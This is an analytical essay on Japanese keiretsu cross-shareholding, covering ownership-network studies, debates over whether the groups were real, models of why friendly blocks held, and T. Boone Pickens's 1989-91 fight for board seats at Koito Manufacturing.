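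Most shareholders in the map owned stakes in only a few companies, while a few owned stakes in many. Over most of the range, the number of shareholders with *k* holdings is proportional to *k* to the power of −1.7, so holders with 20 stakes are a little under a third as common as holders with 10. The 40 largest holders, 38 financial institutions and two trading firms, follow a different pattern. The number of companies a shareholder held stakes in depended strongly on its total assets and hardly at all on its age or profits. This fits the NLI figures, in which large institutions held much of the stable block.

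The map also gives some idea of how tightly companies clustered. A company's clustering coefficient is the fraction of possible pairs among the companies it is linked to that are themselves linked. In a group whose members all owned shares in one another, and in nobody else, it would equal 1. Souma and colleagues report that the coefficient falls steeply as the number of links rises, and they describe the network as locally tree-like. In other words, the companies around a large shareholder mostly had no stakes in each other.

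This is weak evidence against the existence of dense groups. The six groups had only about 200 to 220 members, less than a tenth of the companies on the map, and their banks also held shares in many companies outside the group. The map also leaves out many small stakes, because it relies on shareholder lists that stopped at the thirtieth-largest holder or earlier. A year later NLI used companies' disclosures of the shares they owned as well as shareholder lists, and found about 42,000 shareholding relationships, 17,000 of them mutual, in a slightly larger set of companies.

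A companion study, Souma, Fujiwara and Aoyama's *Change of ownership networks in Japan*, uses each company's top 20 shareholders to compare six years between 1985 and 2003. The number of links per company fell from almost 12 in 1990 to 7 in 2003. The exponent of the power law rose from 1.67 to 1.86, so shareholders with very many holdings became relatively rarer. The study finds a strong correlation between this change and the decline in NLI's two ratios, but the NLI series starts in 1987 and so covers only five of the six years.

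The same study shows why the exponent is a poor guide to managers' insulation. Within Japan, a lower exponent went with more cross-shareholding. But American exponents were lower still, at 1.37 for the New York Stock Exchange and 1.22 for Nasdaq in 2000, although the United States had no comparable system of stable shareholders. A few large institutions with stakes in many companies produce a low exponent whether or not they are loyal to managers.

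A link shows that one company was among the largest shareholders of another on a certain date, but not how that shareholder votes. A bank that always supported the president would appear on the map as an arrow, and so would a listed company building up a stake for a hostile bid. Counts of links also give a stake of half a percent the same weight as a stake of 30 percent. Distinguishing supportive shareholders from hostile ones requires records of what they did at meetings and during bids.

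### The Fable of the Keiretsu

Miwa and Ramseyer argued in *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002) that the groups were largely an artefact of the lists that publishers compiled. They held that the stakes between supposed members were small and that nobody coordinated control of the companies. *Network analysis of Japanese global business* (Bassino, Jensen and Morini, 2017) summarises Miwa and Ramseyer's history of the idea, in which Japanese Marxists devised it in the 1950s, a marketing company called Dodwell adopted it for its directories, and non-Marxist scholars eventually accepted it.

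The dispute is partly about method. If a directory assigns companies to groups by an arbitrary rule, any differences a researcher finds between "group" and "independent" companies may have more to do with size, industry or bank borrowing than with membership.

Some of Schaede's findings fit this criticism. Group companies bought only 6.4 percent of their inputs from other members in 1999, about half the earlier proportion. In 1981, 8.6 percent of directors at group companies had come from other companies in the group, which is hardly enough to put the companies under common control. The usual list of six groups also leaves out the companies around the Industrial Bank of Japan, such as Nissan and Japan Airlines, although one Japanese writer called that group the most influential of all.

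Morck and Nakamura agree with Miwa and Ramseyer that much of the praise for the keiretsu in the 1980s was misguided. Their main evidence that the groups nevertheless existed is their 1999 study of troubled companies, which found that weak keiretsu companies were bailed out repeatedly while independent companies in similar trouble were not. This is a good reply to the charge that the lists were meaningless, because a meaningless list should not predict who gets rescued. It is a weaker reply to the claim about control, because a bank may rescue a borrower to protect its loans, whether or not twenty shareholders would have voted together against a raider.

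Morck and Nakamura answer that the small stakes added up. They cite research on pyramidal groups in many countries, in which a 10 percent stake is enough for control. But the 10 percent in a pyramid belongs to one owner, who can decide alone how to vote it. Ten companies with 1 percent each have the same number of votes but have to agree on how to vote, and Miwa and Ramseyer dispute that keiretsu shareholders did so.

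The sociologists James Lincoln and Michael Gerlach have defended the groups with network statistics. They and their co-authors used Toyo Keizai's data on shareholdings, loans within groups and executives sent from one company to another. According to Morck and Nakamura, these studies typically find that keiretsu connections matter. Several appeared in the 1990s, before Miwa and Ramseyer's article, but they still answer part of it, because records of shareholdings, loans and executive transfers are facts about companies, even when the same publisher also prints a debatable list of groups. However, Morck and Nakamura describe the analyses as "unconditional", meaning that they do not control for other explanations. For example, two companies might be connected because one supplies the other, whether or not they belong to a group.

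Bassino and colleagues looked for the groups outside Japan, using a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 overseas subsidiaries of Japanese companies and concentrating on the manufacturers. They treated two Japanese companies as linked if they had jointly invested in a subsidiary, used software to find clusters of linked companies, and compared the clusters with the membership of the six groups. They conclude that the match is good enough to reject Miwa and Ramseyer's hypothesis, both worldwide and separately for China and Southeast Asia. The car industry was the main exception.

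This is a better test than sorting companies by a directory and looking for differences, because the clusters come from investment decisions. It shows that members of the same group still preferred each other as business partners after cross-shareholding had shrunk a great deal. But joint ownership of a factory in Thailand is evidence only of a business partnership, and business partners don't necessarily protect each other's presidents.

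The groups were therefore probably real, in the sense that members traded with, invested in and rescued one another more than chance or an arbitrary list would explain. Miwa and Ramseyer's narrower point still holds, since none of this evidence shows that members voted under common direction.

### Whether insulation required a group

NLI calculated its ratios without a list of groups, so errors in keiretsu directories could not affect its estimate of the stable block, 45.6 percent in 1991. Many holders of that block were outside the groups. About 1,970 listed companies had at least one reciprocal shareholder that year, roughly nine times as many as belonged to the six groups. Morck and Nakamura report that companies in the six presidents' clubs owned 26 percent of all listed shares in 1990. Even if all those shares were stable holdings, shareholders outside the clubs must have held a large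 part of the stable block.

Such shareholders could vote alike without a leader. For example, an insurer that owns 3 percent of a manufacturer and sells policies to its employees may lose that business if it votes against the president, and its 3 percent will rarely decide the result. It therefore supports him. The manufacturer's banks and suppliers can each reach the same conclusion without speaking to the insurer or to one another.

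Coordination matters more when friendly shareholders have to do something costly. The Mitsubishi companies that bought out the raider at Yowa in 1952 had to agree on a price and divide the shares between them, which separate holders with similar interests would have found difficult. A group could also put pressure on a member that wanted to sell. Miwa and Ramseyer's doubts therefore seriously challenge the view of the keiretsu as an organised defence. They do much less to weaken the claim that managers were insulated, which requires only that enough shareholders had their own reasons to keep their shares and support the existing managers.

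## Why a mutual block holds: voting arithmetic and models

A supplier that owns 1 percent of a customer loses almost nothing by voting for the customer's president, but it loses a good deal by refusing a bidder's offer of 40 percent more than the market price for its shares. Small friendly stakes therefore protect managers only if companies can afford to acquire them and have some reason to turn down such offers. The stakes can be surprisingly cheap to acquire. The refusals are harder to explain, and economists have built several models of them.

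### How small stakes add up

Suppose that 21 companies each own 2.5 percent of every other. Each company then has 20 friendly shareholders, none of which looks dominant, and together they own 50 percent of it. In general, if *n* companies each own a fraction *s* of every other, the friendly block in each company is

*h* = (*n* − 1)*s*

The more companies take part, the smaller each stake can be. To build a block of 50 percent, six companies would each have to own 10 percent of each of the others, whereas 51 companies would need only 1 percent. But the number of holdings rises from 30 to 2,550, and each president has to rely on 50 others instead of five. In real groups the stakes were uneven and many pairs of companies had none, so a company's block was the sum of the stakes that friendly companies held in it.

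A block can win shareholder votes even if it holds well under half of the shares. The table shows the share of outside votes an opponent must exceed to win a simple majority when the whole block supports the managers.

| Friendly block | If all outside shares vote | If 60 percent of outside shares vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 55.6 percent | 59.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 62.5 percent | 70.8 percent |
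| 30 percent | 71.4 percent | 85.7 percent |
| 40 percent | 83.3 percent | Impossible |
| 50 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

The figures come from the expression ½ + *h*/(2*t*(1 − *h*)), where *t* is the fraction of outside shares that are voted. Low turnout helps the managers a lot. If only 60 percent of outside shares are voted, the managers cannot lose once the block reaches 37.5 percent. Mergers and changes to a company's articles need two thirds of the votes cast, so an even smaller block can stop them.

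The middle column also shows how much of the outside stock a bidder must buy to get a majority of all shares if no friendly shareholder sells. In the six large groups, members owned 20 to 25 percent of one another's shares, so a bidder would have needed about two thirds of the rest. At a company where stable shareholders owned 45.6 percent, NLI's average for the market in 1991, the bidder would have needed 92 percent.

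### Votes without new money

Two companies can give each other friendly votes without raising any money. Suppose each has 100 million shares trading at 1,000 yen. Each issues 25 million new shares and sells them to the other for 25 billion yen. The payments cancel out, so neither company has any more cash or machinery, but each now has a friendly shareholder with 20 percent of its votes.

The 21 companies could build their 50 percent blocks in the same way. Each would double its share count by selling 5 million new shares to each of the other 20. It would pay the others 100 billion yen in total and receive the same amount from them.

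Japanese companies also bought many existing shares, which did cost them money. Suppose each of the 21 companies instead spends 20 billion yen buying existing shares in the others from outside shareholders. Financially, this is like the group buying back a fifth of its own shares, which the Commercial Code stopped each company from doing by itself. But after an ordinary buyback, the remaining outsiders have all the votes, because a company cannot vote its own shares. Cross-held shares keep their votes, and the presidents decide how to cast them.

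Under Japanese law, if one company holds a quarter or more of another's votes, the second company cannot vote its shares in the first. Two companies that each owned half of the other therefore could not vote those shares. But 21 companies that each held 2.5 percent of every other could vote all of theirs, because the rule applies to each pair separately and does not add up the stakes of independent companies.

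### What outside shareholders own

Let *A* be the value of a company's operating assets and *V* the value of all its shares, and suppose that the company has no debt. It also owns a fraction *s* of each of the other companies. If the companies are identical, those stakes are worth (*n* − 1)*sV*, or *hV*, so

*V* = *A* + *hV*, which gives *V* = *A*/(1 − *h*)

With operating assets *A* of 100 billion yen and a friendly block *h* of 50 percent, each company has a market value *V* of 200 billion yen. Outsiders own the remaining 1 − *h* of the shares, which are worth (1 − *h*)*V* = *A*, or 100 billion yen. They therefore own the whole underlying value of the companies, even though the presidents direct half the votes.

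The same is true of dividends. If every company pays out everything it earns, including the dividends it gets from the others, half of each payment goes back into the group. The companies keep paying out what comes back until the outsiders have received all the operating profits.

In Morck and Nakamura's two-company example of the zaibatsu breakup, *A* is 100 million yen and *h* is one half, so *V* is 200 million yen, or 100 yen a share. The breakup reduces *h* to zero and *V* to 100 million yen, so the share price halves, as in their illustration.

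The price halves only because the state kept the proceeds when it sold the stakes. If each company had received that money, it would have had 100 million yen in cash instead of in shares, and its own shares would still have been worth 100 yen. The example therefore shows the loss from confiscation, which companies avoid when they sell their cross-holdings and keep the proceeds.

Cross-holdings also inflate the total value of a stock market, because the same assets count more than once. NLI put cross-held shares at 18.1 percent of the Japanese market's value in March 1991, which implies that the market's total value was at least 22 percent higher than the value of everything the listed companies owned apart from those shares.

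The blocks may still have harmed outsiders. The formula treats *A* as fixed, but *A* depends on how well the managers run the company. If a protected president wastes 10 billion yen, the outside shareholders of the group's companies bear the whole loss between them.

Cross-holdings also reduce a raider's reward for improving any single company. Suppose a raider buys shares in one company and raises the value of its operating assets by 10 billion yen. Without cross-holdings, the company would have a market value of 100 billion yen, and its share price would rise by 10 percent. In the group of 21, its market value is 200 billion yen, half of which consists of stakes in the others, so its share price rises by only about 5 percent. Almost half of the gain goes to outside shareholders of the other 20 companies.

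### The gain from selling and the cost of disloyalty

Morck and Nakamura describe a white squire as buying its block to defeat a particular bid and holding it temporarily. Keiretsu members were supposed to hold theirs for decades, even when someone offered a high price.

Economists would analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with one another over and over and can punish disloyalty later. Let *G* be the one-time gain from selling to a bidder, over and above the market price. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of remaining a member in good standing, which the seller would lose from the following year. Let *δ* be the value today of one yen of that benefit a year from now, allowing for interest and for the chance that the relationship ends anyway. A member does better by staying loyal if

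*G* < *b* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Suppose one of the 21 companies holds a 2.5 percent stake in another member, worth 5 billion yen, and a bidder offers a premium of 40 percent, so *G* is 2 billion yen. The company earns 300 million yen a year more from trade with the group than it could earn elsewhere. With interest at 8 percent and no risk that the relationship will end, *δ* is 0.926 and the extra earnings it would lose by selling are worth 3.75 billion yen. That is more than the premium, so the company should refuse the offer.

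If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that the relationship will break down anyway, *δ* falls to 0.833, the future trade is worth only 1.5 billion yen, and the company should sell. Loyalty depends heavily on whether members expect the system to last, so a member that merely suspects the others of losing interest has a reason to sell first.

The size of the punishment also depends on who takes part. If only the company whose shares were sold retaliates, and it accounts for a twentieth of the trade, the seller loses 15 million yen a year. The present value of that loss is less than 200 million yen, compared with a gain of 2 billion yen from selling. To deter the sale, all or most of the group would have to punish the seller, unless the seller did a great deal of its business with that one company.

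A member's decision also depends on whether it expects the others to sell. A bidder who already owns 40 percent of a company needs just over another 10 percent, which he could buy from five of its 20 friendly shareholders. If a member expects five others to sell, it can expect the president to lose his job whatever it does. He then won't be able to return the favour, so the member may as well take the premium. The same group could therefore keep its shares for years or sell them within days, depending on what its members expect of one another.

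The size of *b* is uncertain. Schaede describes group membership as insurance against stock market swings, sharp falls in sales and financial uncertainty. Group companies bought from a member even when its prices were too high, and especially when it was in trouble. The benefit would then be close to nothing in most years and very large in a crisis. A company close to failure would have had much more to lose by selling its shares than one that expected never to need help.

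Morck and Nakamura cite a 1976 finding by the economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa that group membership did not benefit industrial companies. If so, any gains must have gone to the banks, which makes it harder to explain the loyalty of industrial members by profit alone. Profit could still be the reason, though, because a company that gained nothing on balance from membership could lose by leaving if the other members punished it.

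### Who pays for loyalty

The premium would go to a member's shareholders, but the protection goes to its managers. The inequality doesn't capture this, because it treats each member as if it had a single owner who received both the premium and the benefits of staying.

Suppose the member company's president owns 0.1 percent of its shares, so his part of the 2 billion yen gain is 2 million yen. Suppose also that losing his post would cost him 50 million yen, and that a sale would raise his chance of losing it by two percentage points a year because the other presidents would stop protecting him. His expected loss is about 1 million yen a year, which at 8 percent interest is worth around 12.5 million yen today. He will therefore refuse the offer even if his company does no trade with the group.

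When the trade is valuable enough, refusing the premium serves both the president and his shareholders. If the company earned only 100 million yen a year from it, the trade would be worth 1.25 billion yen. The president would still refuse, but this would cost his shareholders 750 million yen. An outsider who sees a member turn down a premium cannot tell whether the refusal helps or hurts its shareholders without knowing how much the trade is worth.

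The other group companies hold half of the votes in the member, and their presidents have the same interest in loyalty as the member's own president. The outside shareholders, who own all of the underlying value, bear the cost of the refusal but have too few votes to prevent it.

The block could survive high offers mainly because of this conflict. A bidder can raise his price until a friendly company's shareholders would clearly gain if it sold its shares, but very little of that money reaches the president, who makes the decision. The bidder would do better to offer the president something personally, such as a guarantee of his job, but a raider from outside the group would find it hard to make that promise credible.

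### Custody of the shares

The other members can only punish a sale they know about. If a company sold its stake and nobody noticed for ten years, it would keep its trade during that time. In the example, the eventual loss of that trade would be worth about 1.7 billion yen today, less than the 2 billion gained from the sale, so selling would be profitable.

The securities firm that kept a group's share certificates solved much of this problem by warning a company when a friendly shareholder wanted to sell. Morck and Nakamura, drawing on work by the economist Paul Sheard, conclude that these warnings made a company's promise to be a stable shareholder credible.

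It did so because the seller could no longer count on ten years of undisturbed trade, and because the other company learned of the sale before it happened. Its president could then telephone the seller to complain or find another friendly company to take the shares. Stopping a sale also costs the group less than punishing one, since members that cut off trade with a disloyal company lose some business themselves.

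The arrangement revealed who was selling but did not forbid sales, so a company willing to quarrel with the group could still sell its shares. It was also of little use against a public offer to all shareholders, because by then the target already knew that friendly shareholders were being tempted to sell.

### A block that can dismiss as well as protect

Twenty presidents who together control half of a company's votes can keep its president in office, and with a little outside support they can also remove him. Berglof and Perotti (1994) model this possibility in *The governance structure of the Japanese financial keiretsu*. In their model, managers value their control, deal with one another over many years, and hold shares and debt in one another's companies. Each manager gains from cooperation but may be tempted to exploit the others.

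In normal times, each manager cooperates because the others could form a coalition and remove him, and this threat also gives the managers a reason to monitor one another. The threat is less effective when a company is in financial distress, and the main bank then takes over enforcement from the other managers. The repeated-game inequality suggests why. A manager who expects his company to fail soon has little future in office to lose, so *δ* is low and the threat of removal no longer deters him.

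Berglof and Perotti report that the model is consistent with how keiretsu companies financed themselves, who held the claims on them and how much they traded within the group. But they developed the model to explain these groups, so this fit is weaker support than a correct prediction about something they had not set out to explain.

Some of the arithmetic fits the model well. Suppose a group holds 25 percent of a company's votes and turns against the president. If everyone votes, the group needs only just over a third of the outside votes to remove him. Outsiders unhappy with the company's results would presumably be glad to vote with the group. A block could therefore be large enough to help remove a president even if it is far too small to guarantee his job.

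It is much harder to show that presidents feared such a coalition. An effective threat does not have to be carried out, so the lack of dismissals by fellow presidents fits an effective threat and an empty one equally well. Presidents might have been very reluctant to remove a fellow president, since each could be next and the club's main purpose was to protect its members.

The evidence partly supports the model's account of distress. Morck and Nakamura (1999) found that more bankers joined the boards of troubled clients, which fits the shift to bank leadership. But they found no sign that these companies' governance improved. They argue that the banks mainly used their influence to protect their loans.

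Even if the model is right, outside shareholders gain little from it. *Revisiting the Issue of Cross-Shareholding*, Hiroshi Osano's short 2008 review of the theories, describes the managers at risk as those who disrupt cooperation among the members or act against the group's goals. A president who paid low dividends and bought loyally from the other members would not have been at risk.

### Takeover threats and managers' time horizons

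Osano's own earlier model, in *Intercorporate shareholdings and corporate control in the Japanese firm* (1996), is more favourable to insulation. It assumes that a manager threatened with a hostile takeover will pursue short-sighted policies to avoid it. Cross-shareholding reduces the threat, so the manager can drop these policies, and under certain conditions the company becomes more valuable.

Suppose a company can spend 10 billion yen on research that will eventually be worth 15 billion, but outsiders cannot judge the research and see only that profits have fallen. The share price drops, and a raider could buy the company for less than it is worth. An unprotected president might cancel the research to avoid this, while a friendly block of shareholders would allow the president to continue it and create 5 billion yen of value.

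This argument holds even if shareholders are patient, because they may still sell too cheaply if they cannot tell good research from waste. But the block protects every president equally, including one who spends 10 billion yen on a project worth 5 billion. Whether insulation raises value overall therefore depends on which kind of project is more common, and that cannot be determined from the model.

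By 2008, Osano was questioning how far either his own result or Berglof and Perotti's could be generalised. He concluded that cross-shareholding between companies with little or no business relationship, which he associates with the Mitsubishi, Mitsui and Sumitomo groups, was more likely to block bids that shareholders would have wanted, and that such companies should avoid it. His doubts carry some weight because he made one of the main formal arguments for the practice.

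A later model makes a nearly opposite prediction about takeovers. In *Cross-Shareholding and Unwinding of Cross-Shareholding Under Managerial Entrenchment*, cross-holdings entrench managers, who serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. The worse they run the company, the more a raider could gain by taking it over. Managers therefore have to unwind their cross-holdings to avoid a takeover, and by giving up their protection they commit themselves to treating shareholders better.

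This is consistent with the voting arithmetic if loyal shareholders will sell at a high enough premium. While holders of half the shares refuse to sell, no raider can get a majority, however much he would gain. In the example with 300 million yen of yearly trade, a member's shareholders would benefit from a sale once the premium passed 75 percent. A bidder could afford to pay that only if he could raise the value of the target's operating assets from 100 billion yen to almost 250 billion, because half of what he was buying would be stakes in other companies that he could not improve. On these invented numbers, the pressure to unwind would exist but be very weak, since managers could run the business at about 40 percent of its potential before the block was in danger.

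It would be even weaker where presidents acted in their own interests, since a higher premium does little for them. The model is therefore more useful for companies whose friendly blocks had already shrunk, or whose friendly shareholders had come under pressure from their own investors to accept good offers.

### Holdings that supported production

The arguments so far are about shareholding as a means of control. Gilson and Roe thought it also made production more efficient. It could do so, for example, by encouraging a supplier to buy equipment useful to only one customer.

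Equipment that can make parts for only one car model is a risky purchase for a parts maker. Suppose it pays 1 billion yen for such a machine. The carmaker can then demand a lower price for the parts, because the machine has no other use. A parts maker that foresees this won't buy the machine, or will buy a general-purpose one that makes worse parts, and both companies will be worse off.

A customer gains less from forcing down a supplier's prices if it owns shares in that supplier. If a carmaker owns 20 percent of a parts maker, every 100 yen it cuts from the price lowers the value of its stake by 20 yen. Osano describes a 2000 model by Sudipto Dasgupta and Zhigang Tao in which the customer's stake serves as an unwritten guarantee that the customer will reward the supplier fairly. He gives Toyota and its supplier Koito as an example.

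Companies outside Japan take stakes for similar reasons. Osano points out that large American companies often own part of a small biotechnology or high-technology firm. In a model by the economist Richmond Mathews, the stake reassures the small firm that its partner will not learn its technology and then enter its market. The United States had no comparable system of protected managers, so such stakes can exist without one.

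However, the incentive depends on the size of the stake. A company that owns 2.5 percent of its supplier gains a net 97.5 yen from every 100 it extracts from it, so the shareholding hardly restrains it. The argument is therefore much stronger for vertical groups, where the manufacturer's stake was large, than for horizontal groups, where stakes were small. It also does not explain why a supplier should own shares in a customer many times its size, unless the holding was a sign of commitment or the customer had asked for it.

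The argument for horizontal groups must rest on votes rather than on each company's share of the others' profits. A manager who cheated one trading partner would face a block of shareholders who also traded with him and had reason to worry about how he would treat them. This block, which would enforce honest trade, is close to Berglof and Perotti's coalition. It has the same weakness, since the shareholders would have to agree to act against one of their own.

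Competitors had another business reason to own shares in each other. Nippon Steel, Sumitomo Metal and Kobe Steel each held stakes in the other two. A steelmaker that profits when its rivals do well has less reason to cut prices. Osano accepts that this may help shareholders in an industry with wasteful competition, but buyers of steel pay higher prices.

If Gilson and Roe are right, the block should be harder to break, because members that depend on one another for production have more to lose by selling. Their argument also suggests that friendly companies that hold shares to secure their trade should, in principle, be willing to sell to a bidder who convincingly promises to continue it on the same terms, while companies whose presidents hold shares to protect one another should still refuse.

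## One case in detail: Pickens and Koito, 1989 to 1991

In March 1989 the American investor T. Boone Pickens bought 20.2 percent of Koito Manufacturing, a Tokyo company that made headlamps for Toyota and other carmakers. He became Koito's largest shareholder, ahead of Toyota, which owned 19 percent. Pickens had made his name by buying stakes in American oil companies such as Gulf and Unocal and selling them at a large profit. At Koito he asked for seats on the board. Over the next two years he raised his stake to 26.4 percent, went to court twice and fought two shareholder meetings, then sold out without winning a seat.

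### Toyota's position at Koito

Koito belonged to Toyota's vertical group and sold roughly half of its output to Toyota, though reports differ on the exact share. In April 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Close-Knit Japanese Firms Frown on Takeovers* put it at more than half of production. *Pickens vs. Japan, Inc* (Pickens, 1990) gave the same proportion, but only for headlights. The Los Angeles Times' *His ‘Victory’ in Japan Has Been No Boon for Pickens*, an opinion piece hostile to Pickens, put it at about 43 percent of Koito's products. These figures are compatible if Toyota bought a larger share of the headlights than of the other parts, or if its purchases fell between early 1989 and the end of 1990.

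Toyota also had former employees on Koito's board, three of the 20 directors according to most reports. Pickens told senators in 1991 that there were four, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Japan's Keiretsu System* (1992). He may have been counting Koito's president, Takao Matsuura, whom he described as a Toyota manager for 28 years. Matsuura was therefore hardly insulated from Toyota, and the case tests only whether a shareholder outside the group could influence him.

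Pickens claimed that Toyota used its position to pay Koito too little for parts. Toyota's 19 percent stake would have done little to discourage this, because the other shareholders would have borne most of the cost. Pickens pointed out that Koito's profits had fallen for three years while Toyota's had risen. But a supplier's profits can fall for many reasons, and he needed to see Koito's accounts to prove the charge.

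### The request for three seats

Pickens bought the shares from Kitaro Watanabe, a car importer and property speculator who ran the Azabu group of companies. Pickens writes in *The Heck With Japanese Business*, his account of the affair, that Watanabe had acquired them from the Koito family, who were reportedly frustrated at Toyota's control of their business. If so, the raid was possible only because insiders had sold.

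Koito at first refused to register the transfer and asked for an investigation into whether Pickens had made the proper filings with the Finance Ministry, but it gave way in April. The Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Denies Deal in Japan Is a Hostile Move* reports that a Koito vice president hoped Pickens's investment firm, Boone Co., would become a "stable shareholder". Pickens then asked Matsuura for three board seats, the same number as Toyota had, and was refused. Cayman Compass' *Raider Boone* (1989) quotes a Koito director, Tamotsu Aoyama, explaining the refusal to reporters: "It is necessary to build a trusting relationship first."

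Pickens took the request to Koito's annual meeting in June. Japanese law required shareholders to hold their shares for six months before filing a formal proposal, so he could only raise it from the floor. About 200 shareholders attended, and the Los Angeles Times' *Denied Seat, Pickens Asks If It's Because He's 'Not Japanese'* reports that he alone raised his hand in favour. The show of hands understates his support, because he held a fifth of the company's shares.

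Shareholders at the meeting elected a board of 20. Nineteen were Koito managers, a count that must include the men from Toyota. The other director came from Matsushita Electric, which owned only 5 percent of Koito but had been its technical partner for 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens, Rejected by Koito Directors, Blasts ‘Japan Inc.’*.

### The dividend and the books

By the autumn of 1989 Pickens owned about 26 percent of Koito. In November he asked the company to raise its half-year dividend from 5 yen a share to 7, and to let his representative argue for the increase at a board meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Board Keeps Pickens Out* (1989), Koito replied that its board meetings were closed to shareholders of any nationality. The extra 2 yen would have brought Pickens only about 83 million yen, or roughly $600,000, on a holding worth around a billion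 dollars.

Access to the books mattered more, since it might have shown what Toyota paid Koito for parts. According to Recio's *Shareholders' Rights in Japan*, a law journal article that draws on material from both sides, a holder of more than 10 percent had a right to inspect company documents, but the directors could refuse if they had reason to think that inspection would hinder the business or injure the shareholders' common interest. In June 1989 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the right did not cover tax returns. Pickens sued again in January 1990 for other unpublished financial information, but withdrew that suit in July 1991. The court therefore never decided whether a shareholder could see the details of Koito's dealings with Toyota.

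The secrecy about prices gave Koito's managers protection beyond the friendly votes. Even shareholders with no tie to Toyota would have found it hard to judge Pickens's main complaint, because they couldn't see the prices and neither could Pickens.

### The 1990 vote

By the next annual meeting, on 28 June 1990, Pickens had held his shares long enough to file formal proposals. He asked for four board seats, for himself and three representatives, as well as a higher dividend, fuller disclosure and an anti-greenmail amendment to the company's articles. In May he had advertised in Japanese newspapers and sent a videotape to more than 4,000 shareholders. He and Koito each reportedly spent more than $1.5 million on the battle.

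The day before the meeting, Koito announced that it held 61.1 percent of the proxies, against about 1.4 percent for Pickens by his own count. The Los Angeles Times' *Koito Says Pickens Will Lose Bid for Board Seats* gives both figures but does not make clear whether they are percentages of all shares. They probably are, because 61.1 percent is close to the 62 percent that Koito's spokesman had described as friendly in April 1989. That 62 percent must have included Toyota's stake, since otherwise the friendly shares, Toyota's and Pickens's would have totaled more than 100 percent.

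On that reading, and assuming that Toyota gave its proxy to the management, the votes divided roughly as follows, in percentages of all shares.

| Holder | April 1989 | June 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickens | 20.2 | 26.4 |
| Toyota | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Other shareholders on management's side | 43.0 | 42.1 |
| Everyone else | 17.8 | 12.5 |

All of Pickens's proposals failed. He was the largest shareholder, and Toyota, which had fewer shares, could not have defeated him alone, but Toyota and the other friendly shareholders together held more than half the shares. Even if everyone outside this block had voted for him, he would have had only 38.9 percent, so he also needed holders of more than 11 percent to desert the management.

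The friendly block was about as large in 1990 as in 1989, so nearly all of Pickens's extra 6 percent seems to have come from other shareholders. He might have won their votes by persuasion, and buying their shares did little to weaken his opponents.

Pickens was closer to being able to block amendments to the articles than to winning a board seat. Amendments needed two thirds of the votes cast. If only the 88.9 percent of shares that had declared for one side or the other were voted, he and his supporters would have 31.3 percent of the votes, just short of the third needed to block an amendment. Analysts had suggested in 1989 that a 33 percent stake might give him enough power to demand greenmail from Toyota.

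Pickens got no seats despite his large minority stake because a majority of the votes could fill the whole board. Cumulative voting, which Recio notes companies in both Japan and the United States could choose not to use, gives each share one vote per vacancy and lets its owner cast them all for one candidate. With 20 vacancies, just over 1/21 of the votes, or 4.8 percent, guarantees one seat, and just over *k*/21 guarantees *k* seats. Under that rule, Pickens could have elected four directors with his first stake and five with his later one. Toyota could have elected three and Matsushita one, the numbers most reports say they had. Under majority voting, neither company could elect a director without other shareholders' votes.

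It is much harder to tell what shareholders without business ties thought of him. Pickens claimed proxies from more than 57 percent of Koito's small individual shareholders, while Koito's side put his support at less than 2 percent of shareholders other than himself. Both figures could be right. If the small shareholders together owned 2.5 percent of the company, 57 percent of their shares would be about 1.4 percent of the total. Pickens may also have been counting only the shareholders who replied.

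The owners of about 11 percent of the shares had declared for neither side. They may have opposed Pickens or simply ignored the vote. Koito had given shareholders plenty of reasons to distrust Pickens, so some of management's 61.1 percent may also have come from people who distrusted him and had no business with Koito or Toyota.

### Koito's case against Pickens

Koito maintained that Pickens had exercised all his legal rights and lost the vote because he was, in Matsuura's words, "new and outnumbered". Matsuura added that Pickens knew nothing about the company's operations. Aoyama argued that a director with Pickens's reputation would damage relations with customers and employees, and pointed out that Pickens's oil company, Mesa, had lost more than $60 million in a year and stopped paying dividends.

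The most serious charge was greenmail. According to Koito, Watanabe had tried in February and May 1988 to make the company buy him out at a premium. The Los Angeles Times' *Koito Accuses Pickens of Greenmail Pact* quotes a 1989 letter in which Matsuura told Pickens that Watanabe had made the attempts with "the very shares you now hold". Koito suspected that the sale to Pickens was a third attempt, using a famous American as a front.

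Azabu's earlier dealings made this easier to believe. Japanese securities law required a holder of more than 10 percent to surrender any profit from buying and selling the shares within six months. Azabu had traded Koito's shares between November 1988 and February 1989 and had to pay the company nearly $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Firm Gives Up Trading Profits*. News reports also said the Finance Ministry was investigating Azabu's failure to declare that its stake had passed 10 percent.

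Koito also argued that the investment made no sense as a source of income. Pickens reportedly paid 3,375 yen a share, or about $840 million for his first 20.2 percent. Koito had earned about $55 million in the year to March 1988. If it had paid all of that in dividends, Pickens would have received $11 million, a return of 1.3 percent. At the actual dividend of 5 yen a share per half-year, the return was 0.3 percent. He needed either a higher share price or a buyer willing to pay a premium.

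But this was true of many Japanese shares at the time. Recio notes that they had returned an average of 22 percent a year between 1973 and 1987 despite low dividends, because prices rose so much. A long-term investor could have hoped for similar returns. Pickens always denied seeking greenmail, and he later testified that he had never asked Koito for it and that Koito had never offered it. He had also proposed an anti-greenmail clause, which Koito called camouflage.

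### Who bore the risk

Until December 1990 Pickens refused to explain how he had paid for the shares. A new rule then required anyone with 5 percent or more of a listed company to disclose the purpose of the investment and any agreements affecting it. The Japanese government had introduced the rule partly because of American pressure for more openness. Under the rule, Pickens's lawyer admitted that Watanabe had provided the money for the entire 26.4 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Pickens Tells Who Financed Koito Stake*, 1990). It came through another of Watanabe's companies, Azabu Building.

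Pickens had therefore bought at least part of the stake with money from the man who sold it to him, and the loan was secured on the shares. If the shares lost $300 million in value and Watanabe could claim only the shares as repayment, Pickens could hand them over and Watanabe would bear the loss. If Pickens was also personally liable, he bore some of the risk, but according to the opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times*, the stake was worth $1.2 billion, more than his net worth. His lawyer would not discuss the terms.

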